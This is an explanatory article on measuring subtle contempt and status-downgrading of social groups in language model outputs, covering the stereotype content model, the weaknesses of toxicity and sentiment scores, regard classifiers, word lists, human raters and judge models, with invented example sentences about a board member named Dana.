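# Detecting contempt and status-downgrading of groups in language model outputs

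## What are contempt and status-downgrading, and how do they show in text?

Contempt is the attitude of looking down on someone as inferior. Status-downgrading is the broader term for portraying or treating a group as less able, less prestigious or less worth hearing than a comparable group, with or without hostile words. Language models often describe people and the groups they belong to when they write stories, summarize job applications, mark essays or explain the news. Developers have worked hard to keep slurs and insults out of these descriptions, but a text without either can still present one group as slower or less reliable than another, or as suited to lower-status work.

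An invented example shows how quiet this can be. Someone asks a model twice to introduce Dana, who has just joined the board of a town library. The two requests differ in one detail, which is where Dana grew up. (Researchers call this a counterfactual pair, because they can put a reliable difference in the output down to the one thing they changed.) The model writes:

> Dana grew up in the city. She asks sharp questions about the budget, and the board has come to rely on her judgement.

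> Dana grew up in the countryside. She has a kind word for everyone, and the board is helping her get to grips with the budget.

The second text isn't rude, and some readers would find it friendlier than the first. But the city Dana examines the budget, while the country Dana needs help to understand it. One pair is weak evidence, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If the same difference appeared across hundreds of pairs, the model would be downgrading country people. The same pattern in reverse, across as many pairs, would mean it was downgrading city people.

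### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists often use the stereotype content model to describe what happened to the country Dana. In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) argued that people judge a group on warmth, meaning whether it has good intentions, and competence, meaning whether it can act on its intentions. They thought that most stereotypes were mixed, with a high rating on one dimension and a low rating on the other, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated prejudice as plain dislike.

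The researchers tested the idea with surveys. One set of people listed the groups that American society sorts people into. Others then rated each group from 1 to 5 on warmth traits, such as sincere and good-natured, and competence traits, such as intelligent and confident. The researchers asked for society's view rather than the raters' own, partly so that nobody would feel tempted to give a socially acceptable answer.

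In the first full study, student respondents' ratings put 13 of 23 groups in clusters that were mixed on warmth and competence. Asians, Jews, feminists, businesswomen, Black professionals, northerners and rich people averaged 4.04 on competence and 3.12 on warmth. A cluster that included housewives, elderly people and blind people showed the reverse, averaging 2.49 on competence and 3.62 on warmth. Poor Whites, poor Blacks and welfare recipients scored low on both. Southerners and blue-collar workers scored in the middle. Black people had also scored in the middle in an earlier study, but when the researchers asked separately about Black professionals and poor Black people, they found that two different stereotypes had cancelled each other out in the average for the broader group.

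Each combination has its own typical emotion. The table also lists each combination's social position and the treatment that a later extension of the theory predicts.

| Stereotype | Perceived position | Emotion | Predicted treatment | Examples from the US surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | High status, not a rival | Admiration | Help and cooperation | Middle class, students |
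| Warm, less competent | Low status, not a rival | Pity | Help mixed with neglect | Elderly people, disabled people |
| Competent, less warm | High status, a rival | Envy | Cooperation in calm times, attack in bad ones | Rich people, Asians, Jews |
| Neither warm nor competent | Low status, a rival | Contempt | Attack and neglect | Welfare recipients, homeless people |

The country Dana belongs in the second row. A small change would move her to the last row: "She tends to repeat what she hears, and the board has learned to check her figures." That sentence is still civil enough for a reference letter, but it portrays her as neither capable nor trustworthy.

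Fiske and colleagues cite older work by Donald Campbell and Robert LeVine on rural and urban stereotypes. In that work, country people are seen as close to the earth and, by those who look down on them, as lazy and primitive. City people are seen as clever and, by those who dislike them, as greedy and dishonest. Urban groups can therefore be stereotyped negatively too, but for a lack of warmth rather than competence.

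### Why high status looks like ability

Fiske and colleagues traced stereotypes of a group's competence to its status, and stereotypes of its warmth to competition. Observers see a group in good jobs and infer that its members must be competent, much as they infer a person's character from a single act. The inference is also comforting, because it makes the social order look deserved. A group whose goals seem to clash with the observers' own looks ill-intentioned, while a group that competes with nobody can seem warm. People at the bottom can also count as competitors if others think that money spent on them comes out of everyone else's share, which is how welfare recipients end up in the contempt row.

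The link between status and competence is one of the stronger results in this literature. When the students' ratings were averaged by group, status and competence correlated at .98, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) reported an average correlation of .77 in data from 17 nations. The link between competition and low warmth is much weaker. Across the same samples, the correlation between competition and warmth averaged −.17 and was statistically significant in only 70% of them.

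Correlations between a group's status and its perceived competence don't show which affects the other, and perhaps more able groups simply gain higher status. The 2008 review describes an experiment that tested whether status affects perceived competence. Pairs of strangers played a short game in which a shuffled card decided who was the "boss" and who was the "subordinate". Players rated the bosses as more competent even though the roles were random. They denied that the set-up had influenced them and attributed their ratings to their partner's personality. When the experimenters described the procedure to other people, none of them expected it to affect their own judgement.

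This matters for text because a character's role signals status. If a story makes the country Dana the person who puts out the chairs, readers are likely to think she is less able, even without any statement about her ability. Stereotypes also change when a group's social position changes. Americans in the nineteenth century saw the Chinese labourers who built the railways as neither competent nor trustworthy. Later Chinese immigrants, many of them entrepreneurs and technical experts, were stereotyped as very competent but lacking in warmth.

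### From stereotype to treatment

Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007), in *The BIAS Map* ("behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes"), extended the theory to behaviour. They sorted treatment by whether it helps or harms and by how much effort it takes. Active harm means attacking or harassing, and passive harm means excluding, ignoring or demeaning. Active help means assisting or protecting, and passive help means cooperating out of self-interest. They argue that warmth governs the active kinds, because a group's intentions call for a quick response, and that competence governs the passive kinds, because people seek out those who have something to offer and overlook those who seem to have nothing.

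In a nationally representative telephone survey of 571 American adults, the predicted links between stereotypes and treatment had correlations between .55 and .77 in absolute value across groups. But respondents were reporting how Americans in general treat each group, so the figures describe beliefs about treatment rather than observed treatment.

Passive harm is the important part of the map for a study of polite text. Cuddy and colleagues define it as treatment that diminishes people's social worth, which is close to a definition of status-downgrading. A chatbot trained to be civil will seldom attack anyone. It can much more easily leave a group out of the conversation, give its members minor roles, or take their opinions less seriously.

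### Contempt and its neighbours

In ordinary speech, contempt overlaps with anger, hatred and disgust, but the differences affect what to look for in a text. Anger is a response to a wrong or an obstacle, and it can be aimed at superiors as easily as at inferiors. People feel it towards the poor mainly when they blame them for their poverty. Contempt is aimed only at inferiors. According to Cuddy and colleagues, so is disgust, but it brings an urge to get the offending thing out of sight. They also cite a proposal by Paul Rozin and colleagues that anger responds to breaches of individual standards, contempt to breaches of the community's standards, and disgust to breaches of divine standards.

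People can hate a group without having a low opinion of its abilities. Peter Glick, who helped develop the theory, has argued that genocidal hatred most often targets successful minorities whom others envy. Nazi propaganda, for example, credited Jews with enormous powers. A detector built to find either hatred or contempt could therefore miss the other.

Philosophers have described contempt as essentially a refusal of respect. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant described it as denying someone the respect owed to any human being, and held that this is always wrong. P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), though not about contempt, helps explain why anger can be more respectful. When we resent people, we treat them as answerable for what they do rather than as cases to be managed. If the board had quarrelled with the country Dana over the budget, it would at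 least have been treating her as someone with a view.

The psychological evidence for contempt as a distinct emotion is weaker than the table suggests. In the 2002 surveys, the scale that Fiske and colleagues labelled contempt combined eight feelings, including anger, disgust, hatred and shame, because respondents' ratings of them rose and fell together, so it can't be used to separate contempt from the others. The cluster of poor people, homeless people and welfare recipients had the highest contempt rating of any cluster, at 2.50 out of 5, but its pity rating was higher, at 3.39, which the theory had not predicted.

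A later experiment on imaginary immigrant groups fit the theory less well. Three of the four emotions appeared where the theory predicted, but the low-status, competitive group, which should have drawn the most contempt, drew less than some of the others. Cuddy and colleagues suspect that people were unwilling to admit to contempt, since most gave neutral answers. They also cite brain-imaging work in which a region that normally responds to people did not respond to such groups. They connect this with dehumanization, the denial of qualities held to be human. Their suspicion is reasonable, but brain regions have many functions, so the imaging is weak evidence about attitudes.

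The evidence for the low opinion of competence is much stronger than the evidence for the feeling that is supposed to go with it. This helps when studying language models, because a text can show a low opinion whether or not there is any feeling behind it.

### Why kindness can also downgrade

Like contempt, pity involves looking down on people, but without blaming them. Cuddy and colleagues describe it as compassion combined with an implicit sense of superiority. They call the prejudice that goes with it paternalistic, because it casts the observer as a guardian. Their usual example is the elderly. People help them, sometimes more than they want, but also talk down to them and give them worse medical care.

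The warmth in such portraits depends on the group posing no threat. Fiske and colleagues argue that praise for being sweet rewards people for staying in a subordinate place, and they mention the advice once given to women not to seem too clever. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2021), which presents a computational version of the stereotype content model for analysing text, makes a related point about flattering stereotypes. Saying that all women are nurturing assigns them a role, whether or not they have the wish or the talent for it. A compliment can therefore cause one of the harms of stereotyping that the paper lists, the denial of an equal place in society.

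Comparison seems to bring out this kind of praise. *Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which people judged two groups side by side. They tended to rate the more powerful group as more competent than warm and the less powerful group as more warm than competent, as if to balance the two. The effect disappears when the status difference looks illegitimate or the groups are in conflict. The Dana texts follow the same pattern. One mentions her kind word for everyone where the other mentions her judgement, and both contain about the same number of pleasant words.

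Offers of help are not always condescending. Some new board members do struggle with budgets, and saying so may be both true and considerate. The example is objectionable because the model's only evidence about Dana's abilities was where she grew up.

### Are these the right dimensions?

The stereotype content model has serious rivals. The main criticism is that its surveys covered only warmth and competence, or closely related traits, so researchers could hardly have found any other dimensions. In *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) asked participants how similar pairs of groups were, without saying in what respect. They used the answers to draw a map on which similar groups lay close together, then checked which traits lined up with the map's directions.

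The model's two dimensions were agency and beliefs. Agency here means socioeconomic success (power, wealth and status). Beliefs ran from conservative and religious to progressive and secular. Communion, the model's term for warmth, showed up as closeness to the centre rather than as a separate dimension, so groups with middling status and beliefs looked trustworthy and groups at the extremes looked cold.

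The two camps then ran studies together. Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2020), in *Groups' warmth is a personal matter*, collected ratings from 2,356 people in the United States, Germany, South Africa and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Raters largely agreed about which groups had status and which were conservative. They agreed less about warmth, because each person tended to see warmth in groups that resembled them in status and beliefs. Averaging the ratings hides this disagreement. If one rater gives men a warmth score of 0 and women 100, and another does the reverse, both groups average 50 and warmth seems not to matter. When the researchers analysed individuals, they found people using all three dimensions of status, beliefs and warmth. The defenders of the stereotype content model accepted beliefs as a dimension, and their rivals accepted warmth.

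A researcher testing whether a language model rates a group's competence lower than the public does can compare the model's rating with a fairly stable public view. There is no similarly stable view of warmth, especially for political and religious groups. A model that describes evangelical Christians or socialists as cold may match the opinion of half a country and offend the other half, so the researcher has to state whose view is the standard or compare the model's treatment of one group with its treatment of another.

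A further dispute concerns warmth itself. Abele and colleagues, who between them represent five competing theories, agreed to split each main dimension in two. Competence divides into ability and assertiveness, and warmth into friendliness, or sociability, and morality. The split has good support. Statistical analyses of ratings in English, French, German, Polish and Chinese recover all four parts. Morality also carries more weight than friendliness in what people think of others, and an attack on someone's morals feels more threatening to their reputation than an attack on their manners. (Other researchers have gone further and sorted stereotypes into fourteen dimensions.)

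The country Dana has "a kind word for everyone," which makes her sociable but gives no reason to trust her. The city Dana gets no such compliment, but the board relies on her. A single score for warmth could rank the country Dana higher and hide the fact that the board trusts the city Dana.

### Where to look in a model's output

The result of any of these tests depends on the kind of model. A base model is trained only to predict text. Given the start of a page, it continues with words that would plausibly follow, so it can reproduce attitudes common in its training text. A chat model is a base model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Nearly everyone who uses a language model today uses a chat model. The extra training is one reason why any prejudice in a chat model's output is likely to be politely worded.

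*LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (Ostrow and Lopez, 2025) suggests that this politeness can hide a ranking of groups. In August 2024, Ostrow and Lopez asked three models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and a chat version of Llama 2, how society sees seven groups defined by gender or sexuality. They put similar questions to 97 people. The models generally refused to apply negative words, and their average ratings stayed between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, while people's ranged from 2 to 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama rated the groups higher than people did but placed them in much the same relative positions, with nonbinary people among the outliers in each case. The questions asked about society's views, so the answers may show knowledge of a stereotype more than agreement with it. The study also included no base model, so it can't show how much of the upward shift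 came from the extra training.

The most obvious place to look is in trait descriptions, the adjectives a model attaches to a group. In surveys of American students spread over 75 years, about 60% of the adjectives they picked for ten ethnic groups concerned warmth or competence, according to Cuddy and colleagues. Another place to look is in the roles a model gives characters in stories. A Dana from the city might chair the finance committee, while a Dana from the country bakes for the fundraiser. Psychologists call language agentic when it describes a person leading, deciding and achieving, and communal when it describes them helping and caring. Readers can infer traits from roles. When experimenters described fictional "city workers" and "child raisers", people gave them traits that matched the usual stereotypes of men and women.

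A model can also judge people by how they write. If Dana submits the same proposal in standard English and in a country dialect, the model might give the dialect version a lower mark. Human listeners often judge people with nonstandard speech to be friendly but less competent, which matches the pity row of the table. If Dana is the user and mentions her village while asking about the budget, the model may give her a simpler answer than she needs, or praise her for asking such a good question.

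Finally, downgrading can appear when a model has to choose between people. Someone may give it two applications for the library's finance committee and ask which person to appoint. The answer may be just a name, with no adjectives or tone to examine, and a single answer is rarely suspicious because one applicant has to lose. A researcher can see the downgrading only by swapping the applicants' backgrounds many times and counting how often the country candidate loses with the same record.

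## Why do toxicity and sentiment scores miss them?

Researchers checking a model's output for prejudice have often started with automatic toxicity and sentiment scores. A toxicity score estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive, and a sentiment score estimates how pleasant its words are. Neither would be likely to flag the text about the country Dana, because it has no rude words and several pleasant ones.

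### What a toxicity score measures

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the tool, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw will shut Perspective down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective's influence will last longer, because the developers of Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, trained it on data that Jigsaw released.

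Developers build this kind of classifier from comments in online discussions. They show each comment to several people, who mark whether it is toxic and whether it contains an insult, a threat and so on. The label is the share of people who said yes, so a comment that eight readers out of ten call toxic gets 0.8. One of the largest training sets, from the platform Civil Comments, has more than 1.8 million labelled comments. The developers then train a language model to predict the label from the words of the comment alone. The finished classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1.

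Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub question about Detoxify, explains this number as a probability. "You are an idiot" might score 0.8 because eight out of ten people would find it toxic. A text that scores 0.8 is therefore not twice as nasty as one that scores 0.4. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score doesn't reliably predict how many people would find a text toxic either, because Jigsaw scaled it on a data set in which exactly half the comments were toxic, a proportion not found in real conversations. Researchers also have to choose a cut-off above which they call a text toxic. Many use 0.7, often without giving a reason.

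The classifier can change too. Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without announcing it. Researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence openings for testing models. The number of openings labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a public ranking of 37 language models changed order.

For detecting contempt, the training labels are a bigger problem than the scale. They record which comments in online discussions people found toxic. Hardly anyone would call a sentence about a board helping a new member with the budget toxic, so a classifier that has learned its task well will score that sentence near zero.

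### What a sentiment score adds up

VADER, a common sentiment scorer, uses a dictionary that rates how pleasant or unpleasant each word is. It combines the ratings of the words in a text and adjusts for context, such as "not" before "good", to produce a score between −1 and 1. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) counted a text as positive at 0.5 or above and as negative at −0.5 or below, and later researchers have used the same cut-offs.

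In the Dana example, the country version could easily get the better sentiment score. The words "kind" and "helping" would probably raise its total, while the highest praise in the city version, that the board has "come to rely on her judgement", has few words that are in a sentiment dictionary.

### Polite belittling and confining praise

Toxicity detectors already have trouble with mild hostility between people. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online arguments about AI, a detector missed 24 of the 112 posts that people had marked as toxic, and 10 of those 24 used sarcasm or mild derision towards a person or group. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's scores matched human judgements of incivility poorly at every cut-off. They also report that Perspective regularly misses hatred that readers need background knowledge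 to recognize. A chatbot's polite belittling is milder than any of this, so detectors are likely to miss even more of it.

Insults phrased as praise can be even harder to detect. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) give the example "You are so smart for a woman", which people take as an insult although its only strongly charged word is a compliment. They didn't measure how often classifiers miss such insults, but in the classifier they studied, positive words about women did not raise the toxicity or insult scores, so it would probably not flag the sentence about women. Their example of the opposite is "Muslims are grieving", which has negative sentiment but insults nobody.

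A sentence that calls the country Dana sweet and says she does her best contains no openly demeaning phrase like "for a woman". A classifier can miss the insult because it scores each text without comparing it with others.

### When the name of a group raises the score

Classifiers can also flag harmless text as toxic. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, probably because words for some groups appear so often in abusive comments that a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as a sign of abuse.

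Nejadgholi and colleagues looked for this effect in an open classifier whose developers had already tried to remove it. They completed the sentence "Muslims are …" with adjectives ranging from very negative to very positive, and converted the resulting sentences into the numbers the classifier uses internally to represent text. They then shifted the representations of 1,000 random tweets slightly towards those of the sentences and counted how often the toxicity score rose.

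In sentences about "these people", only negative adjectives raised the score. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, positive adjectives raised it too, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation would make the classifier more likely to call it toxic. For disabled people, even very negative adjectives had no effect.

The method counts how often a score rises but not by how much, so some of these effects may be too small to move a text's score past a cut-off. The study also tested only seven groups, which did not include men, Christians, White people or country people, so it can't show whether naming those groups has a similar effect.

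The two prompts in a counterfactual pair differ in the group they name. If that name reappears in the output, it may raise one text's toxicity score even when the model has treated both groups alike. Dhamala and colleagues dealt with this by replacing people's names with "Person", and the names of religions, professions and political groups with "XYZ", before scoring. This prevents the false alarm but can also hide contempt, since "smart for an XYZ" is insulting only to a reader who knows what XYZ stands for.

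### Why low toxicity says little about a chat model

Dhamala and colleagues' BOLD data set contains 23,679 sentence openings from Wikipedia articles about 43 groups, sorted by profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. The researchers had models complete each opening and scored the results. These were older models with none of a modern chat model's safety training, yet the toxicity classifier flagged fewer than 0.5% of the texts as toxic, so a low toxicity score on ordinary prompts is not much of an achievement. The researchers suggest that models seldom write anything so extreme unless a prompt provokes it, and that a classifier trained on social media may not suit encyclopedia-style text.

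Chat models score low on toxicity even when the prompts are hostile. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested five older chat models, including GPT-3.5 and a chat version of Llama 2. At most 1.5% of the outputs were toxic on hateful prompts from ToxiGen, and at most 5.9% on the toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts. But the same models' failure rates ranged from 3.5% to 89% on a test of whether they would carry out harmful requests.

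Small differences between models' toxicity scores may be unrelated to prejudice. In *TriEval* (2026), four models averaged between 0.05 and 0.085 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and all four refused every negative prompt. Models that discussed the request before declining it scored slightly worse than those that refused at once, so the ranking mostly reflected how the models refused.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports that OpenAI's recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of requests for forbidden content, including hateful content, and that the test no longer gave a useful signal of progress. (A language model grades the responses against OpenAI's policies, so the result isn't strictly a toxicity score.) OpenAI moved to harder conversations, where models still differ. In figures it published with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, scores for avoiding hateful content ranged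 from 0.81 to 0.94 out of 1. GPT-5.5 scored 0.87. OpenAI investigated and attributed this to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that open models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 often matched the tone of toxic prompts, with toxicity probabilities above 98%, although ordinary prompts generally produced harmless text. A toxicity test can therefore still catch a model that repeats abuse, but it can't show whether polite text is respectful of the people it describes.

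*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of disrespect as its own category, disparagement, which it defines as behaviour that reinforces the idea that some groups are less valuable or less deserving of respect. But it measures disparagement by how often a model refuses to answer prompts built around disparaging claims. A model could refuse all of these prompts and still write that the country Dana needs help with the budget when the prompt doesn't ask it to disparage her.

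### Regard as a first remedy

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring regard, which is how a text affects the reader's opinion of the people in it. In the paper's best-known example, GPT-2 continued "The Black man worked as" with "a pimp for 15 years", while it made the White man a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and president of the United States. Two popular sentiment programs rated the sentence about the pimp as neutral because none of its words is especially unpleasant in itself. The sentence still has negative regard, since most people look down on pimps.

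The researchers wrote ten sentence openings, five about reputation ("XYZ was known for") and five about work ("XYZ worked as"), and replaced XYZ with a woman, a man, a Black person, a White person, a gay person or a straight person. Language models completed the sentences. The researchers picked 360 of the completed texts, half with positive sentiment and half with negative, and changed the group's name back to XYZ so it couldn't sway the raters. Three people then rated each text for sentiment and regard.

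Raters were instructed to consider what a sentence reveals about the person. Being a doctor raises regard, and being a waitress has no clear effect. Being murdered by a neighbour has no effect, however grim the words, because it is something done to the person. Being fired usually lowers regard because it suggests a fault, whereas being laid off usually doesn't.

Human ratings of sentiment and regard had a correlation of .95 for sentences about reputation. For sentences about work, that correlation fell to .70, and VADER's sentiment scores correlated with human ratings of regard at only .54. People describe jobs in neutral words, and readers judge the prestige from what they know about the job. This is a good reason to distrust sentiment scores when a model assigns roles to characters in a story.

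In BOLD, Dhamala and colleagues found that sentiment and regard gave different results for texts about male and female actors. Women had a slightly larger share of texts with positive sentiment, though the difference could have been due to chance. Men had a larger share of texts with positive regard in all six sources (Wikipedia and five model set-ups). In Wikipedia, the shares were 38% for men and 31% for women. Men also had more texts with negative regard in every source except GPT-2's output, so these figures don't show that the sources simply favoured men.

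To score new texts automatically, Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier on 212 of their labelled sentences. It was right about 78% of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences, so its true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) applied it alongside VADER and Detoxify, but only to gender and race, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) used it to compare models' answers with Wikipedia text. It may not work for other groups, such as country people or socialists.

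### Low warmth or low competence?

Regard would be too coarse a measure even with a perfect classifier. In the researchers' examples, a person known for kindness and a person described as smart both gain regard, so a model could praise one group only for its kindness and another only for its intelligence, and both would get the same scores. Negative regard is just as ambiguous, since a reader may think less of someone for being dishonest or for being incapable.

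The labelling rules also exclude some of the most relevant sentences. One example in the instructions describes an accommodating person who does what others tell him. Raters had to mark this description as mixed because some people would think well of him and others badly. The training set included only texts that most raters had called positive, negative or neutral, so the classifier learned nothing from texts that most had found mixed. A later version adds a fourth label, "other", but this doesn't show what the mixture consists of.

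The table compares the measures on four short sentences about Dana, using invented values. Regard is −1 for negative, 0 for neutral and 1 for positive. Warmth and competence run from 1 to 5, as if human raters had scored them separately.

| Sentence | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Sentiment (−1 to 1) | Regard | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is from the country, so the board checks her figures. | 0.02 | 0.0 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
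| Dana is a sweet country girl who does her best with the budget. | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Dana is a gay woman on the library board. | 0.45 | 0.0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Dana is from the city and cleverly bends the budget her way. | 0.03 | 0.4 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

Only the third sentence has a noticeable toxicity score, though it disparages no one. Its regard score is correctly neutral. Regard also flags the first sentence, which sentiment misses, but it gives the same score of −1 to the fourth, which describes Dana as very able but untrustworthy.

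Suppose a model wrote the first two sentences about country people and the last about city people. The country sentences average 0.035 on toxicity, and the city sentence scores 0.03. On sentiment, the country average is (0.0 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.4, the same as the city score. Regard for country people averages (−1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0, because the confining praise cancels out the belittling, so city people, at −1, appear to be the only ones treated badly. But country people average 1.5 for competence and 4 for warmth, while city people score 5 and 1. Only the last two columns show that the model has downgraded both country people's ability and city people's honesty.

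## How well do dictionaries, human raters and judge models recognise them?

The warmth and competence scores in the Dana table came from imaginary raters. To get real scores, researchers can count words, ask people, or use another language model, called a judge model. Competence is harder than warmth for both people and judge models to score. This is a problem for studying status-downgrading, which is largely about competence.

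### Counting words

Nicolas, Bai and Fiske (2021), in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, built word lists for the main dimensions of stereotypes. They started with 341 words from earlier research and their opposites. When they asked 201 Americans to describe social groups in their own words, the 341 words matched only 20% of the answers. The list had "thief", for example, but not "robber". They added related words from WordNet, a database that links words to their synonyms and opposites, to get 14,449 words in 28 lists. These covered 84% of the answers from a new sample.

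Words on the warmth and competence lists have a direction. A word at the high end, such as "friendly" or "intelligent", counts as +1, and a word at the low end, such as "unfriendly" or "unintelligent", counts as −1. A text's direction score is the average over its matching words. Suppose a model writes:

> Dana is friendly and sincere. She is dependent on the treasurer and unable to explain the budget, but she is determined to learn.

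"Friendly" and "sincere" are warmth words, so the warmth score is (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1. "Dependent", "unable" and "determined" are competence words, so the competence score is (−1 − 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = −0.33. Within competence, ability scores −1 because "unable" is the only ability word, and assertiveness scores 0 because "dependent" and "determined" cancel out.

This method gives the wrong score to some simple sentences. "Dana is not competent" scores +1 for competence because the count ignores "not". "Dana is so intelligent that the board checks her sums twice" also scores +1, as does "Dana relies on a competent treasurer", which compliments the treasurer. Nicolas and colleagues acknowledge the problems with negation, sarcasm and words that have several meanings. Their morality list includes "setup" because it can mean framing an innocent person, so a story about a new computer setup could lower Dana's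 morality score. The original text about the country Dana would get no competence score, rather than a low one, because "Get to grips with the budget" probably contains no competence word.

The researchers tested the lists on 500 obituaries that two people had also rated. The direction scores correlated with the human ratings at .39 for ability and .24 for status. Correlations this weak can still reveal an average difference across many texts, but they are too weak for judging a single text. According to *Words of Warmth* (Mohammad, 2025), a later comparison, *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024), found that the expanded lists did not capture warmth and competence well. Mohammad suggests that expanding lists through synonyms is risky because near-synonyms can carry different attitudes, as "slender" and "skinny" do.

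Mohammad instead had people rate more than 26,000 English words directly. On average, about eight people rated each word for sociability and eleven for trust, from −3 to +3. A word's warmth score is whichever of its two ratings is further from zero. The ratings are very consistent. When Mohammad split the raters into random halves, the two halves' scores correlated at about .95.

Raters can be consistent and still mix up the dimensions. "Birdbrain" insults someone's intelligence, yet raters gave it −2.62 for trust, perhaps because they disliked the word in general. Mohammad's competence scores come from an older lexicon of "dominance", so they may reflect power better than ability.

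To score a group, Mohammad takes the percentage of high-warmth words in texts that mention it and subtracts the percentage of low-warmth words. If 12% of the words in a model's texts about country people were high in warmth and 4% were low, the score would be 8 points. That score means little without the score for city people to compare it with. In American and Canadian tweets, the word "elderly" appeared among words high in warmth and low in competence, which matches the pity stereotype. Mohammad warns against using this method to draw conclusions about a single sentence and recommends comparing hundreds or thousands of uses, which a researcher testing a language model can easily generate.

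Word lists can also contain the attitudes they are supposed to detect. The politics list that Nicolas and colleagues started from puts "narrow-minded" at the conservative end and "open-minded" at the liberal end. If a model called conservatives narrow-minded, this list would classify the word as a description of their politics rather than as contempt.

### Asking people

People can understand negation and irony, but they don't always agree about what a sentence implies. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026) published W&C-Sent in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*. The dataset has 1,633 pairs, each a social media post and a person or group it mentions. The targets are Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Barack Obama, women, religious people, atheists and climate activists. Four to seven people rated each pair from −3 to +3 on trust, sociability and competence, giving 0 if the post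 was neutral or contained nothing relevant.

One post asks everyone who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting can continue "for the grown ups only". It contains no slur, but human raters gave religious people −3 for both sociability and competence, and 0 for trust. Another post calls Clinton a liar and a cheat, and raters gave Clinton −3 for trust but +1 for competence. Human raters can therefore distinguish a low opinion of someone's honesty from a low opinion of their ability, even in an angry post.

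The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence, meaning that disagreement about competence was 70% as large as chance would produce. Even when the researchers reduced the scale to low, neutral and high, two raters gave the same answer about competence only 52% of the time, compared with 63% for trust and sociability.

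People can agree about a group's reputation and still disagree about what a particular sentence implies, so this result only seems to conflict with the surveys in which people largely agreed about which groups have high status. Many of the posts attack someone's honesty or manners and hardly mention ability, so raters had to guess or choose neutral. Alpha also tends to be low when most ratings are close together. Agreement might be higher for texts that are openly about ability, such as job references.

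Given this low figure, a single rater's view of a single sentence is weak evidence, so a study of status in model outputs needs several raters per text and many texts. Averages are steadier than individual ratings, though competence remains the weakest dimension. When the researchers split the raters into halves, the halves' average scores correlated at .56 for competence and .76 for trust. The low figure also means that a judge model can't be tested against a firm set of correct answers, since a judge that differs from the average rating may still agree with some of the raters.

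Raters may also disagree along group lines. Religious and nonreligious raters might read the post about "grown ups" differently, and averaging their ratings would hide the difference. Ayesh and colleagues released the individual ratings, so others can examine how raters differed.

The dataset has few mixed descriptions like the country Dana's. Only 159 of the 1,633 pairs had a positive average on one dimension and a negative average on another. Sentiment correlated with all three dimensions (.72 for trust, .73 for sociability and .61 for competence). A judge could therefore do fairly well on W&C-Sent just by detecting whether the writer likes the target, but still miss a friendly sentence that belittles someone.

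### Judge models on the same posts

Ayesh and colleagues then asked six language models to rate posts from the dataset. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. For comparison, it also shows how often a program would be right if it always gave the most common score.

| Dimension | Human agreement (alpha) | GPT-5.2, exact score | GPT-5.2, within one point | Most common score, exact | Most common score, within one point |
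|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.60 | 41% | 87% | 22% | 58% |
| Sociability | 0.50 | 31% | 83% | 26% | 67% |
| Competence | 0.30 | 28% | 73% | 24% | 60% |

GPT-5.2 was within one point on competence 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the fixed answer. The older GPT-4o did better, at 80%. BERTweet, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on part of the dataset, reached 86%. The test set had only about 330 pairs, so gaps of a few points between models may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that good training examples can matter more than using a newer general-purpose model.

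Including a few examples in the prompt often made the language models perform worse. In 102 of the resulting errors that the researchers examined, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 often defaulted to a neutral rating or took sarcasm literally.

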